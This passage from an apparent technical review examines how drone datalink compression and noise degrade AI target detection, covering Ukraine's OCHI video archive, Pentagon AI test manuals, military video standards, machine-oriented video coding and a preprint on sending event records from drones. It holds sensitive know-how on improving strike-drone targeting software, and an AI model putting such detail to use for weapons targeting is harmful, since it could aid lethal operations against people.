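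If the software ran on the ground, live flights would have given it video sent over a real link. But the radio path on a test range is likely to be short, clear and free of enemy jamming, so the video may be better than in combat. A single flight also does not show how accuracy changes with bitrate, because the bitrate is whatever the link provides that day.

Comparing the software with users' existing methods also fails to measure how many targets are lost because of the link. In the example with 100 vehicles, suppose analysts who watch the same feed find 50 of the 80 that survive compression. The software finds 64, so the test would show that it is worth having. But neither the analysts nor the software can find the 20 that the encoder erased, so the comparison would not reveal that loss.

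### Ukraine's archive of front-line video

Ukraine has collected drone video on a far larger scale, from front-line crews. OCHI, a non-profit system, gathers and analyses video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that it had collected 2 million hours since 2022, as RNZ (2024) reported in December 2024. The footage comes from both reconnaissance and strike drones, according to dev.ua, and Dmitriev sees it as training material for AI. DroneXL (2024) reported that the system took in about 6 terabytes of new video a day.

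If collection began with the invasion in February 2022, 2 million hours is an average of about 1,900 hours a day. At 6 terabytes a day, that is roughly 7 Mbps. Daily intake has probably grown since 2022, in which case the true average bitrate is lower. Either way, this is the bitrate of the stored files, not of the links. A ground station can save a noisy or blocky picture at 7 Mbps with all its flaws.

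The received stream is usually the only record of a strike drone's flight, because the impact destroys the drone and any memory card on board. An archive made only from memory cards would therefore leave out the final approach to the target, the footage a developer of strike software needs most.

### Analogue and digital links

Many small strike drones send analogue video, while camera drones such as the Mavic send compressed digital video. OCHI's published totals do not separate the two types of video, which degrade in different ways. A digital encoder removes faint detail to save data. An analogue transmitter discards little detail, but noise covers the picture as the signal weakens.

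The faint 2 x 2 target from the earlier example is 10 brightness levels lighter than the ground. With a coarse quantisation step, H.264 rounds the target away, and every later frame that copies the same block lacks it too. If an analogue link instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels to each pixel, averaging over the target's four pixels reduces the noise to 5 levels. The target then stands out by only two standard deviations, and a detector would confuse it with many random specks. Averaging over four frames as well reduces the noise to 2.5 levels, so the target stands out by four standard deviations. This assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and that the target stays still, and neither is quite true on a real link. Even so, software can recover some of the signal from analogue noise by combining frames, which may be impossible after quantisation.

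Recording an analogue feed can add compression damage to a picture that is already noisy. The ground station has to digitise the picture and usually compresses it. An encoder can't predict random noise from the previous frame, so the noise uses up bits that would otherwise describe the scene. A model trained on such recordings learns from pictures that are both noisy and compressed, while a model running on the live analogue signal gets pictures that are noisy but not compressed.

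### Software on the ground and on the drone

RNZ reports that both sides in the war use AI to identify targets in images. Published tests of software that works on received video streams are much rarer than reports of its use. The clearest example is the test of Kostiv's vehicle tracker on combat video from social media, though it could not measure how much the stream had reduced the tracker's accuracy.

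*Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, a 2025 conference paper from Kyiv by Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues, compared three detectors for use on drone video streams. YOLO found 96.2% of the military objects in the test images, Faster R-CNN 94.7% and SSD 90.9%. These shares match 327, 322 and 309 out of 340 objects, so the first two detectors would differ by only five objects. None of the paper's three measures (share of objects found, box overlap and speed) counts false alarms.

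The team does not specify a codec, bitrate or type of link in its description of its method. It chose 250 test images because adding more changed the scores by less than 0.00001. This check shows when the average has settled for one kind of image. If all the images are sharp, adding more of them won't show how the scores change at 500 kbps.

Recognition software on the drone can process the camera's picture before the link degrades it. It also keeps working when jamming cuts the radio, which matters most for a strike drone in the last seconds of its approach. But if developers train the software on footage received over the link, the training images are worse than the ones it will see in use. Katakol and colleagues found that this mismatch lowers accuracy on road scenes, more so with stronger compression, and that restoring detail in the training images recovers some of the loss. They did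 not test analogue noise.

### What follows from training on received streams

Software that runs on the ground can be trained to handle compression at no extra cost by using an archive of received video. The frames already carry the damage caused by real encoders, radios and decoders, including smears from lost packets that JPEG compression can't imitate. In most of the retraining experiments described earlier, matching the compression in the training images to the compression in use recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. The benefit will be smaller where the archive's links differ from the current ones, for example after crews switch from analogue to digital radios.

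Scores on such an archive are too high because nobody can label a vehicle that the link erased. Received footage could contain far more erased vehicles than a clean dataset does. These vehicles account for the whole difference between the 80% and the 64% in the Maven example.

The archive is also a poor basis for deciding how much bandwidth to buy, because a developer can measure how much accuracy a better link would add only by comparing received frames with the camera's own. Developers can compress the stored frames further to see how fast accuracy falls from there, but they can't restore the frames to measure the accuracy already lost.

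Testing on saved footage introduces a further bias. If the radio fails completely, there is no video to store, so the archive under-represents the conditions in which the software would do worst. The test measures how well the software works when there is a picture, but an operator would also need to know how often there is none.

### The Pentagon's manual

The National Academies found in 2023 that the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had not published formal guidance on testing AI. DOT&E has since issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. The manual covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as nearly all the detectors in the studies discussed so far do. It excludes generative AI, so it probably does not cover vision-language models like the one Xu tested on drone video.

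Under the manual, training, validation and test datasets "should be operationally representative". The manual uses "will" instead of "should" for the independent test set, which testers must withhold from the developers. A detector on the ground operates on decoded video, so a literal reading would rule out testing it only on video recorded on the aircraft. But a programme office could just as easily read "representative" to mean the right terrain, weather and vehicles.

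The manual doesn't mention bitrate, codec, frame loss or received quality. It uses the word "compression" only for shrinking an AI model, which developers may do to fit it on a small computer. Several provisions would still apply to a datalink if testers chose to read them that way. The last column below is an interpretation, not the manual's wording.

| Provision in the manual | Force | What it could mean for video from a drone |
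|---|---|---|
| The independent test set allows for "spurious or erroneous inputs" | Will | Include frozen pictures, smears and frames in which the decoder repeated old pixels |
| Testers put the trained model into a simulated, planned or other operational environment | Must | Run the detector behind the decoder that units will use |
| The test strategy lists measures to check again when the system changes, for example with a "new data feed" | Must | Repeat the test after a change of codec, radio or bitrate |
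| Testers measure how closely the test data match the operational environment | Suggested as an example | Compare bits per pixel and quantisation settings in the test set with those recorded in flight |
| Testers make it possible to detect data drift in time | Must | Warn the operator when the encoder starts to coarsen the picture |

The third provision matters because changing the link does not change the model. A team that retests only after a model update could therefore move from a 5 Mbps link to a 1 Mbps link without noticing that its old results no longer apply.

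Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about how programmes interpret these rules. Testers who must hide the independent test set from the software's developers are unlikely to publish it. Outsiders also can't tell from the public manual whether a programme tests at several bitrates and loss rates.

### Guidebooks and the National Academies report

Pentagon manuals and instructions set requirements for programmes, and guidebooks add detail, as Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explained in a webinar for testers, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. The relevant guidebook is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It covers developmental tests, which come before operational tests and check whether a system meets its technical specification.

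Its executive summary lists "Model sensitivity to small changes in input" among the reasons why testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, and warns that such factors undermine attempts to generalise from particular tests. For drone video, this implies that a good score at 20 Mbps is weak evidence of performance at 500 kbps. That is an inference, since neither the summary nor the introduction mentions video compression or datalinks. Requirements for test data would belong in the later chapters on data preparation and model assessment, so their absence from the summary does not show that the guidance lacks them.

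Jordan and Sparrow invited their audience to help with a second version, where testing at different bitrates would be an obvious addition. Onboard recognition may fall partly under the Department of Defense's separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

The National Academies report comes closer to naming the problem. It says that the data AI models receive in operations is subject to "sensor noise, data dropouts, faulty equipment" and other disturbances. These affect all sensing systems, according to the report, but how AI models behave under them is poorly understood, and the models often fail in brittle and unexpected ways. Data dropouts broadly include lost frames, but the passage doesn't mention bitrates or codecs, or prescribe a test for these conditions.

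The chapter on Air Force testing also warns about narrow links, in this case because they make it harder to send data back for retraining and new models forward. Commercial tools for maintaining AI models often assume a constant, high-bandwidth connection, which the National Academies committee considered unrealistic for most Air Force operations. A drone unit could have video too coarse for its detector and also a connection too slow to send back the examples that would improve the detector.

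The committee recommends that equipment in the field record both the model's behaviour and the data stream the model consumes, which for a detector on the ground is the received video. It also expects aircraft to record data from their sensors for retraining. Together, these recordings would provide the missing evidence, a matched pair of sensor data and received video for testing the link, provided their timestamps are kept aligned.

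### The military video standards

The Motion Imagery Standards Profile collects the US military's video standards, and STANAG 4609 is the NATO counterpart. Both exist mainly so that one force's ground station can play another's video, along with data such as the time and the camera's position. But H.264 streams at 50 kbps and 5 Mbps can be equally valid, and a ground station may play both without error even if a detector finds nothing in the 50 kbps stream.

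The board responsible for the US profile has discussed transmitted quality. At the board's 2010 conference, Kopansky and colleagues presented an H.264 study of how to get the best picture from a given bitrate when a link can't carry full resolution at the full frame rate. The abstract treats quality as a property of the video and doesn't mention recognition software. It also doesn't state whether the profile or STANAG 4609 sets a minimum for received quality or a way to test it.

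The AI manual's reference list includes neither standard, so Pentagon testers would not find them there. A programme can therefore have one team checking that the video meets the format and another checking the model's accuracy, but nobody responsible for checking the model's accuracy on that video.

### The case for each kind of test

Tests at transmitted quality can be repeated without a live link. The link differs on every flight, so when two models are tested on separate flights, the radio may explain the difference in their scores. A fixed set of clean images avoids this problem, but so does replay. Testers can store a received stream and replay it to every new model, or run clean recordings through the real encoder and a saved log of lost packets. The National Academies report describes replay of collected data as one of the standard methods for testing autonomous vehicles.

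Links also change faster than test plans. A result for H.264 at 1 Mbps becomes much less useful once the aircraft gets an H.265 encoder, while a score on clean images remains valid. Testing every case also takes a long time. Three codecs, six bitrates and three loss rates make 54 combinations, which at two hours each would take four and a half days on one machine. By comparison, Maven was changing its software about every 32 hours.

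Testing at a few link conditions avoids most of this cost. Suppose a detector's recall is 0.80 at 2.5 Mbps, 0.60 at 500 kbps and zero when the video stops. If a unit's link spends 70% of the time in the first condition, 25% in the second and 5% in the third, average recall is 0.56 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.71. For another unit, whose link splits 40%, 50% and 10%, it is 0.62. The second unit doesn't need a new test because only the weights change. This method fails if the codec changes or if the video is degraded in a way that none of the three conditions represents.

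Testing at source quality can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. In the DOTA-C benchmark, one version of the RoI Transformer detector scored slightly higher than another on clean images but clearly lower on JPEG-compressed images, so a buyer who compared only clean scores would have chosen the one that handles compression worse. A confidence threshold chosen on clean video can also be too high for the received stream.

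Developers still need to test on source-quality video to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the link. Source-quality video also suits tests of a detector that runs on the aircraft, because the detector processes frames before they are encoded. Even then, saved recordings are only a substitute, since the memory card holds compressed video and the detector may read directly from the camera.

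But the link still matters to the test when the detector runs on the aircraft, because the Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how the model works with its users, who still watch the transmitted picture. An onboard detector could correctly mark a vehicle that compression has erased from the operator's screen. When asked to confirm the target, the operator would see a box around bare ground and might reject the correct detection, or learn to approve boxes without seeing what is in them.

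## Sending regions or reports instead of full video

The experiments so far compressed the whole picture and measured what a detector or a viewer could still find. Other proposals change what the aircraft sends. It can spend most of its bits on the parts of the frame that matter, add sharp still images of those parts, or do the detection itself and send only a short report. Making more of these decisions on board reduces the data sent, but it also leaves people on the ground less able to check the results.

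### Region-of-interest coding

An encoder can choose a different quantisation step for each block. Region-of-interest coding uses a fine step around likely targets and a coarse one everywhere else. The result is still ordinary H.264 or H.265 video, so standard decoders can play it.

At 1 Mbps and 30 frames a second, a 1024 x 576 frame has about 33,300 bits for its 2,304 blocks, or 14.5 bits per block. Suppose people and their immediate surroundings fill 5% of the blocks. Limiting the background to 5 bits per block leaves about 195 bits for each of the other 115 blocks, 13 times the average.

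Sending regions is difficult because the aircraft has to know where the targets are before it encodes the frame. A detector on the ground can send their positions back, but they are out of date when they arrive. In *Towards Live Video Analytics with On-Drone Deeper-yet-Compatible Compression*, Guo and Peng (2021) therefore widened the regions to include places where vehicles are likely to be, such as roads and car parks. Their drone also sent distant parts of the scene at higher resolution than nearby parts, because distant vehicles look smaller. In one frame, the nearest vehicle covered 200 times as many pixels as the farthest. The drone also used its own speed and direction to predict how the picture would shift, which left less residual to send.

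On 100 minutes of video of homes, local roads and highways, a system that combines region-of-interest coding with two other techniques cut the data 9.5-fold compared with the baseline. Vehicle detection lost at most 1.5% of its F1 score. It is unclear how much of the saving came from region-of-interest coding alone. The system ran at only 10.1 frames a second. It assumes vehicles are on roads, which suits traffic monitoring but would work against a search for vehicles hidden in a field, because the field would get the coarsest quantisation in the frame.

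Preserving extra detail on tracked objects doesn't always help the software that receives the video. Xu blurred the background of drone video, kept every object tracked on board at full resolution, and encoded the result at about 100 kbps. A vision-language model then answered questions about the video with accuracy 2.2 percentage points lower than with plain H.265 at that setting. It was better at confirming events that had happened (74% against 66%) but worse at recognising that nothing had happened (53% against 60%). The model received only 16 frames per question, each shrunk to 378 x 378 pixels, so it could use little of the preserved detail. A detector working on full-size frames might have gained more.

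### Low-rate video with sharp stills

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, split the link into two channels, one for continuous H.265 video of the whole scene and one for small JPEG stills of selected objects. The aircraft crops the stills from the camera's original frames, before video compression degrades them, and sends each with its frame number, box coordinates and track number. On the ground, a classifier labels the object from the still, and this label replaces the one derived from the blurred video.

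The plan was to compare five ways of choosing stills with video alone, at the same total bitrate. At the lower of two rates, video alone would get 0.80 Mbps, while the hybrid would get 0.65 Mbps for video and 0.15 Mbps for stills. The rule that Trukhina and Vashkelis propose ranks each candidate by

score = (0.5 x uncertainty + 0.3 x smallness + 0.2 x novelty) / cost in bits

An unfamiliar small car with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 has a numerator of 0.87. A large truck that the ground has already identified might have values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give a numerator of 0.13. If the truck's picture also takes four times as many bits, the car's score is about 27 times the truck's.

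The pilot of May 2026 tested much less than this. It used one 1280 x 720 sequence at 15 frames a second from UAVDT, a public set of drone videos of traffic. The video took 0.801 Mbps, or 0.058 bits per pixel, almost the same as the 1 Mbps streams in the Linköping tests. A small YOLO detector produced 325 detections in 60 frames, and several rules were used to select stills from them. Two of these rules, one strict and one balanced, went through the whole process. Judging by the counts, the strict rule selected at most one object per frame and the balanced rule at most two.

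| | Strict rule | Balanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stills sent | 59 | 110 |
| Average size of a still | 1,364 bytes | 1,540 bytes |
| Data rate of the stills | 12.3 kbps | 25.8 kbps |
| Share of the total data | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Classifier's average confidence on the video crop | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| Classifier's average confidence on the still | 0.154 | 0.166 |
| Stills that raised the confidence | 54.2% | 60.0% |

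Stills take little data. A still of 1,540 bytes is less than a quarter the size of an average video frame in this stream (6,675 bytes). The published shares may be too small, however, because the data rates imply that the stills were spread over about 52 seconds, but 60 frames taken at every fifth frame cover only 20 seconds at 15 frames a second. If all the stills came from those 20 seconds, they took about 3.9% and 7.8% of the data.

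The benefit is much harder to establish. The classifier was trained on general photographs, and its confidence of about 0.15 means it barely recognised the vehicles in either version. Trukhina and Vashkelis had no correct labels for this test, so a rise could reflect greater confidence in a wrong answer. Under the strict rule, confidence rose in 32 of 59 stills, about what chance would give. The balanced rule's 66 of 110 is a little better than chance, but many of those stills must show the same vehicles a few frames apart, so the trials are not independent.

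They have not yet reported the comparison with video alone at the same total bitrate. Near 1 Mbps, giving the video 3% more data would hardly change what a detector finds, so little would be lost by sending a few stills instead. The planned budget would take 0.15 Mbps from a 0.80 Mbps stream, close to where the Linköping detectors began to miss people, and could reduce detections.

The pilot also looked for objects in the compressed video. A still can therefore show a vehicle more clearly if it is visible in that video, but no still will arrive for a vehicle that compression has erased. Running the detector on the camera's frames before compression would remove this limit.

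JPEG itself could be improved for machine recognition, because its standard quantisation tables suit human eyes. In *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026) trained the tables to suit neural networks. In the best case, on a task with many similar classes, the files were 80% smaller at the same classification accuracy. Stills make up only about 3% of the total, so this saving would barely reduce the load on the link, but it would allow up to five times as many stills to be sent for the same data.

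### Video coding for machines

The same idea now has an international standard. Video coding for machines means compressing video to preserve the accuracy of the software that analyses it, whether or not the picture looks good to a person. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which helped develop H.264 and H.265, started work on it in July 2019, according to *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026). The work has two branches, one for video and one for the internal data of neural networks.

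The video branch, called VCM, adds processing before and after a conventional codec. Before encoding, the aircraft can shrink the picture, drop frames or favour regions of interest. After decoding, the receiver enlarges the picture and synthesises the missing frames before the detector runs. MPEG made VCM a Draft International Standard in January 2026 (MPEG, 2026) and a Final Draft International Standard, the last stage before publication, at its October meeting in Hangzhou (SIGMM Records, *MPEG Column*). At that meeting MPEG also set up a study on how to verify the standard's performance, so formal test results are still to come.

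Frame synthesis is risky in surveillance because a synthesised frame may show a vehicle at the position the receiver predicted rather than the one the camera recorded, and a tracker can't detect the error.

The second branch, feature coding for machines (FCM), divides the neural network itself. The drone runs the first layers and sends their output to the ground, where the remaining layers run. MPEG calls this split inference. An early split reduces computation on the drone but leaves far more data to compress. For a 1024 x 576 colour picture, which has about 1.8 million values, the first main stage of the common ResNet-50 network produces 9.4 million numbers, and the last stage produces 1.2 million. FCM reached Draft International Standard at the Hangzhou meeting, one stage behind VCM.

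FCM then packs those numbers into frames and compresses them with a video codec. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2026) compared codecs for this step. Compared with the newest codec, H.266, H.265 needed 1.39% more data on average for the same accuracy and H.264 needed 32.28% more. For tracking, H.265 was 1.81% better than H.266. A drone with an ordinary H.265 encoder chip could therefore use FCM with almost no extra data, provided it can also run the network's first layers.

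The savings over conventional video vary widely with the method. In *Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines* (2025), a neural codec needed 46.2% less data than the H.266 reference software for the same average precision in detection, which would reduce a 1 Mbps stream to about 540 kbps. However, a neural codec has to run on the aircraft, where processing power is scarce.

*Scalable Video Coding for Humans and Machines* (2022) describes a system that saved less data but also served human viewers. Its stream has a base layer for an object detector and an optional second layer that rebuilds the picture. The base layer used 13 to 19% less data than H.265 and H.266. The whole system used less data than H.266 only if people needed to watch less than 30% of the time, so an operator who confirms every target by eye would be better off with ordinary video. If the base layer uses 0.87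 times as much data as H.266 video, breaking even at 30% means that both layers together use about 1.3 times as much.

The same tension is stronger in FCM. *Machines Serve Human* (2025) notes that FCM usually saves more data than VCM but cannot recover the detail a person would want to see. SIGMM Records describes how both methods could serve drones that inspect wind turbines, and lists as an open question whether engineers could verify suspected defects from selected clips. It proposes testing both methods against conventional video and fully onboard analysis, using the same footage and recorded network traces.

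Existing encoders can also be tuned for machine analysis without a new format. A draft technical report from the JVET, the joint team that developed H.266, covers this tuning and had reached its tenth draft by early 2026. For drones already in service, this guidance may be useful sooner than VCM or FCM, because neither the encoder chip nor the decoder would have to change.

### Sending events instead of pictures

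Xu's preprint of November 2026, *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, departs furthest from sending full video. The drone runs the detector RF-DETR and a tracker on board and sends a short record when several tracked objects do something the operator asked about. The operator's request, called a mission card, specifies the type of event, the kind of object and the part of the frame to watch.

Most of the tests concern people converging on one spot. The software reports a convergence when at least three tracked objects close the distances between them by at least 30% and at least 20 pixels, and end up within 120 pixels of one another. Each record averages 25 bytes and gives the event's type, the frames it spans, its position on a 16 x 9 grid and its size. The drone sends one record as soon as it detects the event and another when the event ends, so the first notice of a convergence reached the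 ground about 2 seconds after it began. Waiting for the end would have taken 6.5 seconds.

To compare this with video, Xu encoded the same clips with H.265 at several bitrates and ran the same detector, tracker and event rules on the decoded frames. Using the same software isolates the effect of the link. Recall and precision in the table are measured against 125 events that the same rules derived from hand-marked tracks. The last column gives the share of 1,638 multiple-choice questions that a language model answered correctly from the resulting list of events.

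| What crossed the link | Data rate | Event recall | Event precision | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event records from the drone | 0.13 kbps | 0.67 | 0.79 | 74.3% |
| Position of every track in every frame | 12.2 kbps | 0.69 | 0.74 | 73.1% |
| H.265 video | 998 kbps | 0.68 | 0.75 | 72.6% |
| H.265 video | 103 kbps | 0.58 | 0.74 | 72.7% |
| H.265 video | 64 kbps | 0.42 | 0.66 | 69.2% |
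| H.265 video | 33 kbps | 0.26 | 0.58 | 68.0% |
| H.265 video, 5 frames a second | 31 kbps | 0.22 | 0.75 | 66.2% |
| H.265 video | 13 kbps | 0.06 | 0.78 | 65.6% |
| H.265 video, 2 frames a second | 11 kbps | 0.06 | 0.80 | 65.1% |
| Nothing (the question alone) | 0 | | | 57.4% |

At about 1 Mbps, detection on the ground found as many events as detection on the drone. At about 100 kbps it missed some additional events, and below that its recall fell sharply. At about 32 kbps, keeping 30 frames a second instead of 5 made little difference, so the low bitrate was the main cause of the lost recall.

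The question scores fall far less than recall because 47% of the questions ask about a period when nothing happened. The answer to those is always "no", so software that detects almost no events gets nearly all of them right. With the 13 kbps video, the model answered 97% of these questions correctly but only 38% of the questions about real events. The model scored 74.3% with the event records, but it reached 57.4% by guessing from the wording of the questions. On questions about real events, it scored 66.7% with the records and 34.9% with the question alone.

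In this comparison, event records did about as well as 100 kbps video analysed by the same software, but not measurably better. They used roughly 800 times less data, about 0.13 kbps in total. Most of that was mission cards written on the ground, and the event records alone took about 0.02 kbps.

Short records also hold up better than video over a bad link. When 20% of the event packets were lost, the share of correct answers fell only from 73.9% to 73.6%. Each record is complete in itself, so losing one does not damage the others.

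### Where the event stream failed

Xu had tuned the drone's software on the footage behind those results. After fixing the hypotheses and main comparison, Xu tested the software on 27 other drone clips, which stayed sealed until it was final. The language model answered 61.4% of questions correctly from the event records, compared with 60.3% for a vision-language model watching 100 kbps video. The 1.1-point difference is not significant (95% interval -3.8 to +6.3). The language model did no better with the records than with the question alone, which gave 62.6% correct answers.

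The drone's detection and tracking caused part of the failure. When Xu built the records from hand-marked tracks instead, the score rose to 73.7%, clearly better than the score for video. The drone's software found only 58% of the 92 events, so the method needs better onboard recognition than the drone had.

Another part came from the language model. Given only the question, it correctly answered "no" to 92.3% of the questions about periods when nothing happened, but given a mission card and an empty list of events, it scored 58.5%. A simple program that looked up answers in the same records scored 70.4%. That is encouraging, but Xu devised the program after seeing the main result, so it cannot replace the planned test.

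The new clips were also harder for ground-side recognition. The ground's event recall was 0.55 with the 1 Mbps stream, 0.24 with the 100 kbps stream and 0.07 with the 30 kbps stream, whereas the 100 kbps stream had given 0.58 on the tuning footage. A bitrate that seems sufficient at one location can therefore be too low to detect most events at another, and onboard recognition has a larger advantage in the harder scenes than the first table suggests. These figures also come from analyses that Xu added later.

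Speed was a further problem. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of the kind that a drone can carry, the software ran at 4.5 frames a second over a mix of 720p, 2.7K and 4K clips. When Xu fed it video at 30 frames a second, the frames queued up until the median delay was 92 seconds. To keep pace, the board has to skip six frames out of every seven. Xu simulated the effect by giving the tracker only some of the detections from a faster laptop:

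| Frames processed per second | Event recall | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.69 | 73.9% |
| 15 | 0.58 | 71.9% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 71.1% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 68.4% |
| 4.3 (what the Jetson could sustain) | 0.28 | 67.5% |

The question score again reflects little of the damage. Scores on questions about periods without events rose from 84% to 94% as the software reported less, while scores on questions about where an event took place fell from 74% to 51%.

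The onboard recall of 0.28 is about what ground analysis achieved with 33 kbps video. With this board, an operator who has 64 kbps or more would find more events by sending the video down and analysing it on a faster computer. Below about 30 kbps, even the slow onboard version finds more events. The comparison is rough because the onboard software could use only past frames, while the ground software could use the whole clip. A lighter detector or a faster board would raise the bitrate below which onboard analysis does better.

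The evidence is also narrow. Of the 47 clips used for tuning, 43 are staged scenes from Okutama-Action, all at one sports ground, and 84% of the questions concern convergences. The questions come from the same rules that define the events, so they favour a stream made of such events. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. Xu says an AI coding agent wrote the code, designed and ran the experiments with limited direction, and drafted the text. The sealed test set and the prominent report of a negative result make the numbers more credible, but another group should repeat the experiments before anyone designs a system around the results.

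### What the ground loses without the pixels

On the tuning footage, the drone reported 107 events, about 22 of them false. A record of a false convergence looks exactly like a record of a real one, so an operator who receives only records can't tell which are false.

A still image could settle many of these cases. The pilot's images averaged 1,540 bytes, which takes 1.2 seconds to send at 10 kbps and 12 seconds at 1 kbps. Xu's full system also sends pictures of tracked objects and backgrounds after the records and positions, but it needs about 64 kbps on average, nearly all of it for the pictures. A later version added low-latency video instead. At 10 kbps, its boxes covered 67% of the marked objects, but a detector could find only 2% of those objects in the picture behind the boxes. The display would therefore look convincing, but a viewer would have almost no way to check it.

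Free-form text reports are no safer. Xu also had an onboard vision-language model caption every two seconds of video. The language model scored 48.5% with these captions, nearly nine points lower than with no information, because the captions described gatherings that had not happened.

Missed events are a worse problem than false ones because they produce no message. The drone in Xu's main test missed about 41 of 125 events. The absence of a message can mean that nothing happened, that the detector failed or that a packet was lost. Xu's format includes a message for uncertain cases, but Xu did not evaluate it, and it would not help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

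Video can also be reanalyzed later with better software or to answer new questions. If a commander asks a day later whether a white van was present, event records about people converging are useless. Track positions allow more later analysis than event records. On the tuning footage, they supported the same answers as event records at 12.2 kbps, because the ground station could apply the event rules. It could also apply new rules to the same tracks. But tracks don't include objects that the onboard detector missed.

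A recording on the drone's memory card preserves all of this if the drone returns, but the strike drones in Ukraine do not return. While the drone is flying, the ground station could use an event's time to request the matching clip. Five seconds of 1 Mbps video would take 50 seconds to send over a 100 kbps link, a delay better suited to checking a parked vehicle than to making a decision about a moving one.

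Onboard recognition can find vehicles that compression would erase, but developers need examples of its errors to improve it. If the drone sent pictures only with detections, they would show false alarms but not missed vehicles. To estimate how many vehicles the software misses, the drone would also have to send pictures of places where it reported nothing. Sending one randomly placed 1,540-byte crop each minute would take about 0.2 kbps, more than Xu's entire event stream.
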